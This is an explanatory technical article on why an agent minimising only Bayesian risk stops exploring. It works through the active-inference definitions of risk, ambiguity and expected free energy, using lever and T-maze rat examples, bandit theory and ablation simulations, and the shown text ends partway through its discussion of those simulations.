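# Why an agent that minimises only Bayesian risk does not explore

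## What does it mean for an agent to minimise only risk?

The exploration–exploitation problem arises when an agent must choose again and again between options and can learn about an option only by taking it. To exploit is to take whatever looks best on present knowledge. To explore is to take something else, at a probable cost, because the result may improve later choices. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that receives observations and selects actions: an animal, a person, a thermostat, a program.)

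Suppose an agent can choose between two levers. It knows from long use that lever A pays out six times in ten. Lever B is new, and the agent thinks it equally likely that B pays out nine times in ten or once in ten. The agent therefore expects B to pay out five times in ten on average, so A is the better bet for the next pull. But if B actually pays out nine times in ten, an agent that stays with A misses three payouts in every ten pulls, and pulling A will never reveal this loss.

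Whether the agent ever tries B depends on how it compares actions. A risk-only agent compares them only by how well their expected results match its goals. Simulations and theorems from several fields support the claim that such an agent can stay with A and never find out what B is. The claim has two serious qualifications. An agent that plans around its own future learning can explore without valuing information for its own sake, and an agent that does value information can explore uselessly. All of these claims depend on the meaning of "risk", a word researchers use for three different quantities.

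### Beliefs and expected loss

A Bayesian agent holds its knowledge as probabilities. Some of them concern hidden states, facts about the situation that the agent cannot see directly, such as which make of lever stands in front of it. Others concern parameters, the standing numbers that govern how the world behaves, such as the rate at which a lever pays. The agent's model gives the probability $p(o\mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each hidden state $s$, and its belief is a distribution $q(s)$. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule reweights each state by how well that state predicted it:

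$$q(s\mid o)=\frac{p(o\mid s)\,q(s)}{q(o)},\qquad q(o)=\sum_s p(o\mid s)\,q(s).$$

Suppose the agent pulls B once and B pays. The good make pays with probability 0.9 and the bad make with probability 0.1, so the belief that B is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted pay rate rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If B pays nothing, the belief falls to 0.1.

The agent updates its parameters by the same logic, but more slowly. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a count for each possible result, adds one to it when that result occurs, and uses the count's share of the total as its estimate of the result's probability. If the agent is unsure which hidden state produced a result, it divides the added one among the states in proportion to its belief in each.

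To choose, the agent also needs a loss $L(o)$, a number for how bad each outcome is. Bayes risk is the loss it expects from an action $a$, averaged over its current beliefs:

$$\text{Bayes risk}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\big[L(o)\big]=\sum_o q(o\mid a)\,L(o).$$

Utility is loss with the sign reversed, so minimising Bayes risk is the same as maximising expected utility. If a missed payout has a loss of 1 and a payout has a loss of 0, the Bayes risk of A is 0.4 and that of B is 0.5. B's risk depends only on the average payout rate of its two possible makes. A third lever, known to pay five times in ten, would have the same Bayes risk as B, although the agent would learn a good deal from pulling B and nothing from pulling the third lever.

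### Measuring uncertainty and information

Information theory supplies the missing measurement. The surprise of an outcome is $-\ln p(o)$, which is small for likely outcomes and large for unlikely ones. Entropy is average surprise:

$$H[p]=-\sum_o p(o)\ln p(o).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a certain outcome has none.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) compares two distributions. It is the extra surprise, on average, of someone who expects $p$ when outcomes really follow $q$:

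$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]=\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}.$$

It is never negative, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the answer.

If $q$ is the agent's belief after an observation and $p$ is its belief before, the divergence measures how far the observation moved the belief. The average of this divergence over the observations an action might produce is the action's expected information gain, or epistemic value. One pull of B has an epistemic value of 0.37 nats, and one pull of A has none. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) applies the same measure to a sensor used by an agent whose belief about its position has a variance of 2. A reading has an epistemic value of about 0.55 nats where the sensor's noise variance is 1, and about 0.17 nats if the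 agent moves to a place where the noise variance is 5.

### Goals written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution over outcomes rather than as a separate loss function. This distribution, called the prior preferences, gives higher probability to more desired outcomes. In *The anatomy of choice*, which presents an early version of the theory, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues started by assuming that action minimises the KL divergence between the states an agent desires and the states it can attain.

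Treating preferences as expectations seems odd, since wanting something and expecting it are usually different. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, explain the idea using body temperature. Humans are built to expect a temperature of about 37°C, and no experience can revise that expectation. When a person's body cools, they act to restore the warmth rather than learn to expect the cold. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) state the same condition formally in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, where inference takes the preferences as given and never updates them. Without this condition, an agent stuck in bad circumstances could come to prefer them.

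Much of the literature writes $P(o)$ both for what an agent prefers and for what its model predicts. Champion, Bowman and colleagues criticise this in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* because the two distributions are different objects. We therefore write $C(o)$ for the agent's preferences and $q(o\mid\pi)$ for the outcomes it predicts under a plan $\pi$.

The logarithm of a preference behaves as a utility. Take any utility function $u(o)$ and turn it into a distribution by exponentiating and normalising:

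$$C(o)=\frac{e^{u(o)}}{Z}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln C(o)=u(o)-\ln Z.$$

The constant $\ln Z$ is the same for every plan, so ranking plans by the expected value of $\ln C(o)$ ranks them by expected utility. The corresponding loss is $-\ln C(o)$, the surprise of the outcome under the preferences, and Bayes risk becomes

$$\text{Bayes risk}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln C(o)\big].$$

Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's choices, but it makes the corresponding preference distribution much sharper, which matters once another term measured in nats is added. In a maze example, van Oostrum and colleagues give reward, no reward and loss the weights 3, 2 and 1. Getting the reward instead of nothing is then worth $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41 nats, which is less than the 0.69 nats an agent gains by learning which of two equally likely arms holds the reward.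 With sharp enough preferences, the reward would be worth more. The relative weight of reward and information depends on a parameter that Kandemir and Çelikok call the precision, and they point out that the core theory does not specify its value.

### Expected free energy, written two ways

Active inference agents score each plan by its expected free energy, $G(\pi)$, where lower is better. With preferences over outcomes the definition is

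$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi)-\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln C(o)\big].$$

The first two terms compare the belief about the hidden state before and after the observation. Their average is the expected information gain with a minus sign, and the last term averages to Bayes risk. So

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln C(o)\big]}_{\text{Bayes risk}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

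Bayes' rule gives another grouping. Since $q(s\mid o,\pi)=p(o\mid s)\,q(s\mid\pi)/q(o\mid\pi)$, the difference $\ln q(s\mid\pi)-\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)$ equals $\ln q(o\mid\pi)-\ln p(o\mid s)$. Substituting that into the definition and collecting terms yields

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big]}_{\text{outcome KL risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\Big[H\big[p(o\mid s)\big]\Big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

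Outcome KL risk is the divergence from the outcomes the agent predicts to those it prefers. Ambiguity is the unpredictability in outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, such as the noise of a bad sensor or the randomness of a lever whose pay rate the agent knows.

These two groupings place Bayes risk and KL risk in the same equation, and the difference between them is easy to find. Expanding the divergence gives

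$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln C(o)\big]-H\big[q(o\mid\pi)\big].$$

Outcome KL risk is Bayes risk minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so for a given Bayes risk, an agent that minimises KL risk prefers less predictable outcomes. That entropy is the sum of ambiguity, which is noise in the outcomes, and information gain, which is what the agent might learn. Both therefore lower KL risk. Adding the ambiguity term to KL risk cancels the reduction from noise and leaves the reduction from information gain.

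In the lever example, suppose the agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a payout and 0.1 to nothing. The losses are then 0.11 and 2.30 nats. One pull of each lever scores as follows.

| Quantity, in nats | Lever A | Lever B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| Expected information gain | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Entropy of predicted outcomes | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Outcome KL risk | 0.31 | 0.51 |
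| Ambiguity | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Expected free energy | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The agent chooses A if it minimises Bayes risk or outcome KL risk, and B if it minimises expected free energy. Its beliefs and preferences are the same in every row.

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) uses this structure to relate active inference to older theories. Without the information gain, $G$ reduces to Bayes risk, the objective of Bayesian decision theory. If the preferences are removed instead, $G$ reduces to the objective of optimal Bayesian design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much they will reveal. An agent that minimises $G$ without the information gain is the simplest kind of risk-only agent.

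Epistemic value itself divides according to what the agent is uncertain about. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, call information about hidden states salience and information about model parameters, here $\theta$, novelty:

$$\text{salience}=\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big],$$

$$\text{novelty}=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta\mid o,s,\pi)\,\|\,q(\theta)\big]\Big].$$

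Salience would draw an agent to a signpost, and novelty would draw it to a button it has never pressed. The boundary between them is partly a modelling choice. The 0.37 nats are salience if the modeller treats the make of lever B as a hidden state, but novelty if the modeller treats B's pay rate as an unknown parameter with the same two values and odds. Some models give novelty its own term. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), for example, scores plans by risk plus ambiguity minus novelty.

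In the standard set-up, these agents usually choose with some randomness. The agent that van Oostrum and colleagues describe samples plans with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, so a plan with a better score is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. If Bayes risk replaces $G$ in that rule, the agent still pulls B on about 45 per cent of first pulls. It then learns about B by accident, and this happens less often as its preferences sharpen or as the choice rule gets closer to always picking the best score. The claim that a risk-only agent does not explore is about the score, and it holds most cleanly for an agent that always takes the best-scoring plan.

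The other feature is the kind of plan. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* observes that the standard score evaluates fixed plans, in which the agent settles every action in advance. "Pull B, and go back to A if B gives no reward" is a contingent plan, since the later action depends on what the agent observes. Contingent plans can have a lower expected loss than any fixed plan, even when the loss includes no term for information.

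### Three quantities called risk

Bayes risk and outcome KL risk already share a name. A third quantity, state KL risk, compares hidden states in place of outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(s)\big].$$

Engineers know this as the objective of KL control, in which a controller keeps the predicted distribution of states close to a target distribution.

Friston and colleagues use all three senses in *Sophisticated Inference*. One footnote defines risk as the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, another defines Bayesian risk as expected loss, and the main equation for expected free energy labels the divergence over states "risk". Most other authors use only one sense. Van Oostrum and colleagues and Corva use "risk" to mean outcome KL risk, as do *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, and *Expected free energy as an information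 constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026). Sajid and colleagues use it to mean state KL risk, as do *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026).

Bayesian risk also goes by other names. With its sign reversed, it is called "extrinsic value", "pragmatic value", "utility" or "expected utility", and the Bethe Lagrangian paper uses the term "goal cross-entropy". The sign also varies. In the 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues first equate Bayesian risk with the expected log of the preferences and a little later with the negative of that quantity, though only the negative is a loss.

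In active inference, "risk" refers to a divergence, whereas in statistics it has long meant an expected loss. The active inference usage comes from the account of perception, in which the agent trades accuracy against complexity, the divergence of its beliefs from its prior. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), when the agent looks ahead, complexity becomes risk and accuracy becomes ambiguity.

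An agent's behaviour depends on which kind of risk it minimises. Suppose an agent has the preferences used above and knows two levers well, one that always pays and one that pays nine times in ten. Bayes risk is 0.11 for the first lever and 0.33 for the second, so an agent minimising Bayes risk takes the first, because Bayes risk falls as the preferred outcome becomes more likely. Outcome KL risk is 0.11 for the first lever and exactly zero for the second, so an agent minimising KL risk takes the second, whose outcome probabilities match the preferences.

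That demand can be hard to meet. In the simulations of *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), some agents had "soft" preferences, spread over several states, in a world where every move had only one possible result. No plan could put the agent in several places at once, so no plan could match the preferences. When these agents also received graded preferences to guide them towards the goal, the risk of every plan settled between 2 and 4 and did not clearly separate the plans that solved the task from those that failed.

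State KL risk and outcome KL risk also come apart, provided the agent's sensors are poor. If the preferences over states and over outcomes fit together through the same observation model, then

$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(s)\big]}_{\text{state KL risk}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big]}_{\text{outcome KL risk}}+\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,C(s\mid o)\big]\Big].$$

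The last term cannot be negative, so state KL risk is never smaller than outcome KL risk. Both *Sophisticated Inference* and the 2020 synthesis replace one risk with the other by assuming that this term is close to zero. The assumption is safe if observations reveal the state, but it can fail badly otherwise. For example, suppose a room is either warm or cold and a thermometer is right six times in ten. An agent prefers the warm room with probability 0.9, which implies a preference for the reading "warm" with probability 0.58. A plan that is certain to leave the room cold has a state KL risk of 2.30 nats but an outcome KL risk of only 0.07 nats, because the thermometer will still read "warm" four times in ten.

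Champion and colleagues also conclude that state KL risk plus ambiguity is an upper bound on expected free energy as defined above, so it does not in general equal Bayes risk minus information gain. They further conclude that anyone who wants preferences over both states and outcomes cannot choose the outcome preferences freely. For example, with a sensor as unreliable as this thermometer, no preference over states matches a preference for seeing one reading 80 per cent of the time, because solving for the state probabilities gives 2 and −1.

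Even the term "KL control" varies in meaning. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean minimising state KL risk, and treats "control as inference" and "maximum-entropy reinforcement learning" as other names for the same objective. Corva uses it to mean the goal-seeking that remains when every plan offers the same information, which in Corva's paper is minimising outcome KL risk. The two definitions agree when the agent sees the state directly.

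### The economist's risk and ambiguity

Economists use "risk" and "ambiguity" in senses that don't match the ones used here. Since Frank Knight's work in the 1920s, they have tended to reserve "risk" for gambles with known odds, and since Daniel Ellsberg's work in the 1960s, they have called gambles with unknown odds "ambiguous". They call a person risk-averse if that person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff.

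*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* argues that minimising KL risk produces risk-averse choices, since it steers the agent away from outcomes that are very unlikely under its preferences. An agent that avoids bad outcomes in this way need not avoid variation, and can choose a lever that pays nine times in ten over one that always pays.

The economic and active-inference meanings of ambiguity can rank two options in opposite orders. Lever A has a known rate of six in ten, so an economist would call it risky rather than ambiguous. Its active-inference ambiguity is 0.67 nats, because each pull remains uncertain even when the agent knows everything about the lever. An economist would call lever B ambiguous, at least if the agent had no good grounds for its even odds on the two makes. Its active-inference ambiguity is 0.33 nats, about half that of A, because either make is fairly predictable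 once identified. The agent's uncertainty about B's make appears in the formulas as expected information gain, the term that a Bayes-risk agent leaves out.

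## Why does such an agent settle on a safe option and stop learning?

A simulated rat in a T-shaped maze can enter one of two arms on each trial. The left arm always holds a small reward. The right arm holds either a large reward or nothing, and the rat does not know how often it holds the large one. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) assigns a utility of 2 to the small reward, 4 to the large reward and −2 to an empty right arm. Staying at the start has a utility of 0. A rat that minimises Bayes risk one trial at a time is myopic, meaning that it picks the best action for the current trial and ignores what it could learn from that action.

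If the rat believes that the right arm pays with probability $p$, its expected utility from going right is

$$4p-2(1-p)=6p-2.$$

The rat has never visited the right arm. Its prior count is 0.25 for each of the two possible results there, so it estimates $p$ at 0.5 and expects a utility of 1. The left arm is worth 2, so the rat goes left. It would prefer the right arm only if it estimated $p$ to be above 2/3.

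Suppose the right arm really rewards the rat on three trials in four. Going right is then worth 2.5 per trial, so the rat gives up 0.5 every time it goes left.

### How the choice repeats itself

Going left does not correct this. The rat finds the small reward there, as it predicted, and adds the result to its counts for the left arm. Its counts for the right arm stay at a quarter each. On the next trial it compares the same two numbers, 2 and 1, and goes left again. The rat avoids the right arm because it believes that arm is worse, so it never gathers the evidence that could change its belief.

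After 32 trials the rat has fallen 16 units short of what it could have expected from the right arm, and after 1,000 trials it is 500 short. This total shortfall against an agent that knew the environment from the start is called regret, and here it grows linearly for as long as the rat lives. The rat's condition is usually called incomplete learning, meaning that its beliefs have settled at a point where the action it chooses no longer reveals anything about the truth.

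Each choice is correct on its own. If the rat had only one trial left and believed the odds were even, it should go left. Its predictions about the arm it visits are also always right, so it never sees anything that might make it doubt its model.

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, call a similar loop a "bad bootstrap". It can arise when an agent learns a model of its world while pursuing its goals. Early on, the agent has little data, fits it too closely and mispredicts the effects of its actions. It then acts on those predictions, collects narrow, unhelpful observations and trains its model on them, which entrenches the original error.

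That loop starts from misleading data, as does the textbook example from the theory of bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes an agent that tries each of two options once and then always takes whichever has the better average. If the better option gives no reward on its one try and the worse option does, the agent never returns to the better one. With options that give a reward 90 and 60 per cent of the time, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent. The rat, by contrast, has no data about the right arm, and its starting average alone is enough to keep it out.

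### What the score leaves out

The rat's score for an arm, like the Bayes risk of a lever, depends only on its average estimate. A second rat that has visited the right arm many times, and holds 250 counts for each result, therefore also assigns the arm a utility of 1. But the first rat would learn much more from a visit. In the simulations of Schwartenbeck and colleagues, each result adds half a count, so a single win would raise the first rat's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second rat's by only about 0.0005. Both rats avoid the arm, but only the second has enough experience to justify doing so, provided that experience is a fair sample.

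Switching from Bayes risk to outcome KL risk changes the scores but not the agent's choice. The new scores are calculated from log preferences, which we get by exponentiating the utilities, normalising the results and taking logs. Utilities of 0, 2, 4 and −2 become log preferences of about −4.15, −2.15, −0.15 and −6.15.

| Score for one visit | Left arm | Right arm, believed chance 0.5 | Right arm, believed chance 0.75 |
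|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Bayes risk, in nats | 2.15 | 3.15 | 1.65 |
| Outcome KL risk, in nats | 2.15 | 2.45 | 1.08 |

KL risk rewards unpredictable outcomes, so it narrows the gap at even odds from 1 nat to about 0.3 and lowers the break-even chance from 0.67 to about 0.55. A rat that starts with an estimate of 0.6 therefore goes right if it minimises KL risk and left if it minimises Bayes risk. But the reward for unpredictability doesn't depend on how much the rat has left to learn. The rat with 250 counts for each result gets exactly the same reduction in KL risk as the rat with a quarter of a count for each.

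### Why looking is worth nothing to a fixed plan

The rat could look further ahead by scoring sequences of visits. If each sequence is fixed in advance, though, one that begins with the right arm gets no credit for what that visit reveals, because the later visits can't change in response.

The proof takes two steps. Let $q(s)$ be the agent's belief about whatever it does not know, here the right arm's chance of paying, and let $\ell(s,a)$ be the expected loss of a later action $a$ if $s$ is true. Without looking, the agent expects a loss of $\sum_s q(s)\,\ell(s,a)$. Suppose it will first see an observation $o$ that leaves $s$ unchanged. Its belief will then be $q(s\mid o)$, and it does not yet know which $o$ it will see. By Bayes' rule, the average of these possible future beliefs is the present one:

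$$\sum_o q(o)\,q(s\mid o)=\sum_o p(o\mid s)\,q(s)=q(s).$$

A fixed plan takes the same action $a$ after every observation. Its expected loss with the look is therefore

$$\sum_o q(o)\sum_s q(s\mid o)\,\ell(s,a)=\sum_s q(s)\,\ell(s,a),$$

which is the expected loss without it. In the maze, a first visit to the right arm would raise the expected utility of a second visit to 2.5 after a win and lower it to −0.5 after a loss. The rat thinks these equally likely, and their average is 1, just as before. Lengthening the plan doesn't help. Over 100 trials, going left every time scores 200, and going right once and then left 99 times scores 199.

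The result changes when the later action may depend on the observation. The agent can then choose the best action for each $o$ separately, and

$$\sum_o q(o)\,\min_a\sum_s q(s\mid o)\,\ell(s,a)\;\le\;\min_a\sum_s q(s)\,\ell(s,a).$$

The difference between the two sides is the value of information, which is the reduction in expected loss from being able to act on an observation. It is zero when one action is best whatever the agent sees. If the rat could watch another rat visit the right arm, it would go right after seeing a win and left after seeing a loss, for an average utility of 2.25 on its next trial. The observation adds 0.25 to the rat's expected utility, but only if the rat can choose its arm based on what it saw.

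Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, extends this comparison to longer problems with hidden states. In Wei's analysis, a planner that scores fixed plans carries a single averaged belief into the future, as if it would never observe anything. A planner that foresees its own updates does at least as well from every starting belief. Wei also limits how much one observation can add by letting the planner continue from an updated belief in place of the averaged one:

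$$0\;\le\;\text{advantage}\;\le\;\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\times\text{information gain}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. An observation with no information adds nothing, and even a very informative one may add nothing, because the lower limit is zero however large the information gain.

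Wei's fixed planner can still learn, because it updates its beliefs when real results come in. If it comes across a useful fact, it uses that fact in its next plan, but the prospect of finding one gives it no reason to explore.

Friston and colleagues describe a game with three arms. One outer arm wins and the other loses, and the player does not know which. The middle arm gives no reward but reveals the winner, and the player cannot switch after taking an outer arm. They observe that every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so Bayesian risk gives no reason to prefer the middle arm. This is true only of sequences fixed in advance. A player who takes the middle arm and then the arm it indicates wins whenever the cue is accurate. Minimising Bayesian risk therefore fails to favour the middle arm only if the player is limited to fixed sequences.

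Outcome KL risk needs a separate check because it is not linear in the agent's belief. A planner that carries forward only the averaged belief computes the same KL risk with or without the look, so the conclusion still holds. A planner that scores each possible future belief and then averages the scores slightly penalises learning that the agent is not free to act on. For a fixed second visit to the right arm, the rat's expected KL risk rises from 2.45 nats to 2.58 if it has learned from a first visit. The utility is unchanged, but learning sharpens the rat's predictions, which shrinks the reduction that KL risk gives for unpredictability.

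### When there is nothing left to improve

An agent that minimises KL risk can also stop exploring for a reason unrelated to ignorance. The 2021 paper *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* defines the KL control objective over whole trajectories. Under this objective, if the agent's predictions in its present place match its preferences exactly, its KL risk is zero. No other plan can have a lower risk, so an unfamiliar one can at best tie.

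An agent that prefers a payout with probability 0.9 stays with a lever that pays nine times in ten, even if someone tells it that another lever always pays. The first lever already matches its preference exactly, so the agent loses nothing by its own standard. A curious agent with the same preferences would find only options that match them less well.

In an appendix, Friston and colleagues describe the general form of this situation as a steady state, in which the distribution of final states matches the target and no longer depends on where the agent started. They derive a score for plans that holds in this state. The score reduces to state KL risk when the weight on ambiguity is zero.

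The rat in the maze is far from this limit, with a KL risk of 2.15 in the left arm. This risk would fall to zero only if the rat found the large reward on about 86 per cent of trials and the small one on about 12 per cent, and spent nearly all the rest at the start. The rat would change arms at once if someone told it the true odds. Bayes risk also has a minimum, but an agent reaches it only when it is certain of getting its favourite outcome, which for the rat would mean the large reward every time.

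### The conditions for the trap

A risk-only agent with something to gain stays on the safe option for ever if four conditions hold together:

1. It does little or no planning around what it will later believe.
2. The results of the safe option carry no information about the alternative.
3. Its starting average for the alternative is below the break-even point.
4. It chooses with little randomness.

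An agent that places some value on information can behave in nearly the same way if that value is small compared with its preferences. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, warn that giving information too little weight leads to myopic exploitation and leaves uncertainty unresolved. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) reports that agents with very precise preferences tend not to explore.

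A contingent plan violates the first condition. By the rat's own beliefs, one visit to the right arm loses 1 unit of utility and gains an average of 0.25 on every later trial, so the visit raises total expected utility if more than four trials follow.

Using the safe option can also give an agent information about the alternative. Suppose an agent has two levers and knows that their pay rates add up to 1.5. If it uses a lever that pays six times in ten, it can learn from the results that the other pays nine times in ten, and it then switches without having set out to explore.

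Slivkins and colleagues turn this into a general criterion for the greedy algorithm, which fits the data so far and takes the option that then looks best. They call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the average payoff of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. For self-identifiable problems with finitely many possible payoff patterns, they prove that the greedy algorithm's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time. A problem that is not self-identifiable has a "decoy", a false description of the world in which an option that is actually inferior is best and has the same average payoff as in reality. Starting from one sample of each option, the greedy algorithm has a positive probability of choosing that option for ever.

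Suppose the right arm of the rat's maze gave a reward half the time. The left arm would then be the better choice, and it would hold the same small reward as it does in the real world. The rat therefore can't learn which of these two worlds it is in by visiting the left arm, however often it goes there.

The theorem guarantees only that the probability of failure is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues point out that it could be very small. Their positive result also gives only limited support to greedy choice, because almost any sensible algorithm succeeds when a problem is self-identifiable, including one that does no deliberate exploration.

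If the rat's starting estimate for the right arm were above 2/3, it would go right on the first trial. A rat that overrates the right arm tends to correct its error, because it visits the arm, finds it empty too often and goes back to the left. But a rat that underrates the arm doesn't visit it, so it gets no evidence that its estimate is too low.

But slight optimism gives little protection. With the starting counts and half-count updates used above, the rat prefers the right arm exactly when it has won there more than twice as often as it has lost. Suppose an experimenter pushes it into the right arm once. It has a 0.75 probability of winning, and a win raises its estimate to 0.75, so it chooses that arm again. If it then loses, its estimate falls to 0.5 and it returns to the left arm for good.

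The chance that the rat escapes for good can be calculated from a running total that rises by 1 with each win and falls by 2 with each loss. The rat stays on the right as long as this total is above zero. The total rises by 0.25 per visit on average, and a random walk that never climbs by more than one step at a time stays above zero for ever with a probability equal to its average rise. The push therefore frees the rat permanently in only one case in four. After a win on that first visit, the rat still has a two-in-three chance of ending up on the left, and even after ten wins in a row the chance is about 6.5 per cent.

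*Bandit Social Learning*, a 2023 paper on people who choose in turn and see one another's results, presents the first general theorems on the failure of the greedy algorithm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, a 2026 paper, summarises the 2023 findings that failure remains substantially likely after many initial samples, survives modest optimism or pessimism, and extends to Bayesian agents. In line with the second condition, the 2023 paper notes that the guarantees for Bayesian agents may become weak or empty when the agent's prior links the payoffs of different options, since a result from one option can then be evidence about another.

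Suppose the rat chooses randomly, taking each arm with probability proportional to $e^{-\kappa\times\text{Bayes risk}}$. A larger $\kappa$ makes it choose the arm with the lower Bayes risk more consistently. At even odds, the two arms' Bayes risks differ by 1 nat. With $\kappa=8$, the rat chooses the right-hand arm about once in 3,000 trials, so it has about a 1 per cent chance of trying that arm at all in 32 trials. With $\kappa=1/8$, it chooses the right-hand arm on 47 per cent of trials and soon learns how good it is.

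But the randomness that gets the rat to leave the safe option also stops it from making much use of what it has learned. Even once its estimate reaches 0.75, the rat with $\kappa=1/8$ goes right on only 52 per cent of trials. Similarly, in simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, a precise agent almost never discovered the better arm, and a noisy one developed only a weak preference for it. Tschantz and colleagues add that random action is likely to be an inefficient way to explore a rich environment, where few of the many possible actions are useful.

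A rat that keeps $\kappa$ fixed also never stops visiting the worse arm, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of trials. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, on some problems, regret grows linearly in the same way for control as inference with this kind of random choice. That approach fails to explore because it ignores the agent's uncertainty about its own model.

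## What happens in simulations when the value on information is removed?

The calculations so far predict that a short-sighted rat will stay in the left arm if it minimises only risk and chooses with little randomness. Researchers test such predictions with ablations, in which they delete one part of a working agent and run it again. Here they usually delete the information terms from expected free energy. The result depends heavily on what remains, because an agent with goals but no curiosity can get stuck where an agent with neither would find the answer by chance.

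### A better arm that the rat has never tried

Schwartenbeck and colleagues ran the safe-versus-risky task in experiments of 32 trials. Their complete agent scored each arm by expected free energy, including novelty, which they call parameter exploration, and began by visiting the uncertain right arm. When that arm gave a reward half the time, the agent visited it for about ten trials and then switched to the safe arm. In another experiment, the right arm gave a reward three-quarters of the time, and the agent mostly stayed there.

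The next simulations switched off parameter exploration, kept the chance of a payout at 0.75, and compared a precise agent with a noisy one. A parameter $\beta$ controls the randomness, and precision is on average $1/\beta$. The precise agent had $\beta=2^{-3}$, a precision of 8, and never found out that the right arm was better. The noisy agent had $\beta=2^{3}$, a precision of 1/8. It visited the right arm often enough by chance to learn what the arm was worth, and finished with a weak preference for it.

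The published formulas account for both results. A second setting sharpens the agent's choices by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling. The two agents therefore behave as if $\kappa$ in the earlier calculations were 32 and 0.5. At even odds, the precise agent would try the right arm about once in 80 trillion trials. The noisy agent would try it on 38 per cent of trials, rising to 56 per cent once its estimate reaches 0.75.

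If the simulation follows the published formula, the ablated agent minimises only Bayes risk, although Schwartenbeck and colleagues left the hidden-state term in its score and describe it as seeking outcomes that are both preferred and unambiguous. In their formula, this term is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. The only hidden state in this version of the task is the rat's location, which the rat knows, so the term should be zero and the rest of the score is Bayes risk. Each result is a single illustrative experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often such agents fail.

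A later comparison ran 100 experiments per agent, with a right arm that gave a reward either 85 or 15 per cent of the time. One agent had preferences and novelty, another had preferences and the hidden-state term, and a third had preferences alone. When the reward rate was 85 per cent, the novelty agent soon settled on the right arm, the preferences-only agent did so much more slowly, and the hidden-state agent took the safe arm every time. When the rate was 15 per cent, the novelty agent had no advantage, because the safe arm was the correct choice from the start.

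The slow learning of the preferences-only agent is hard to interpret, because Schwartenbeck and colleagues also made its choices noisier. They set its action precision to 1 and the other two agents' to 8. According to the formulas, it would choose the right arm on only about 75 per cent of trials even after learning that the arm gives a reward 85 per cent of the time. Comparing the hidden-state agent with the novelty agent is cleaner, because they have the same action precision. The hidden-state agent's extra term should be zero in this task, so the two differ only in whether they value novelty.

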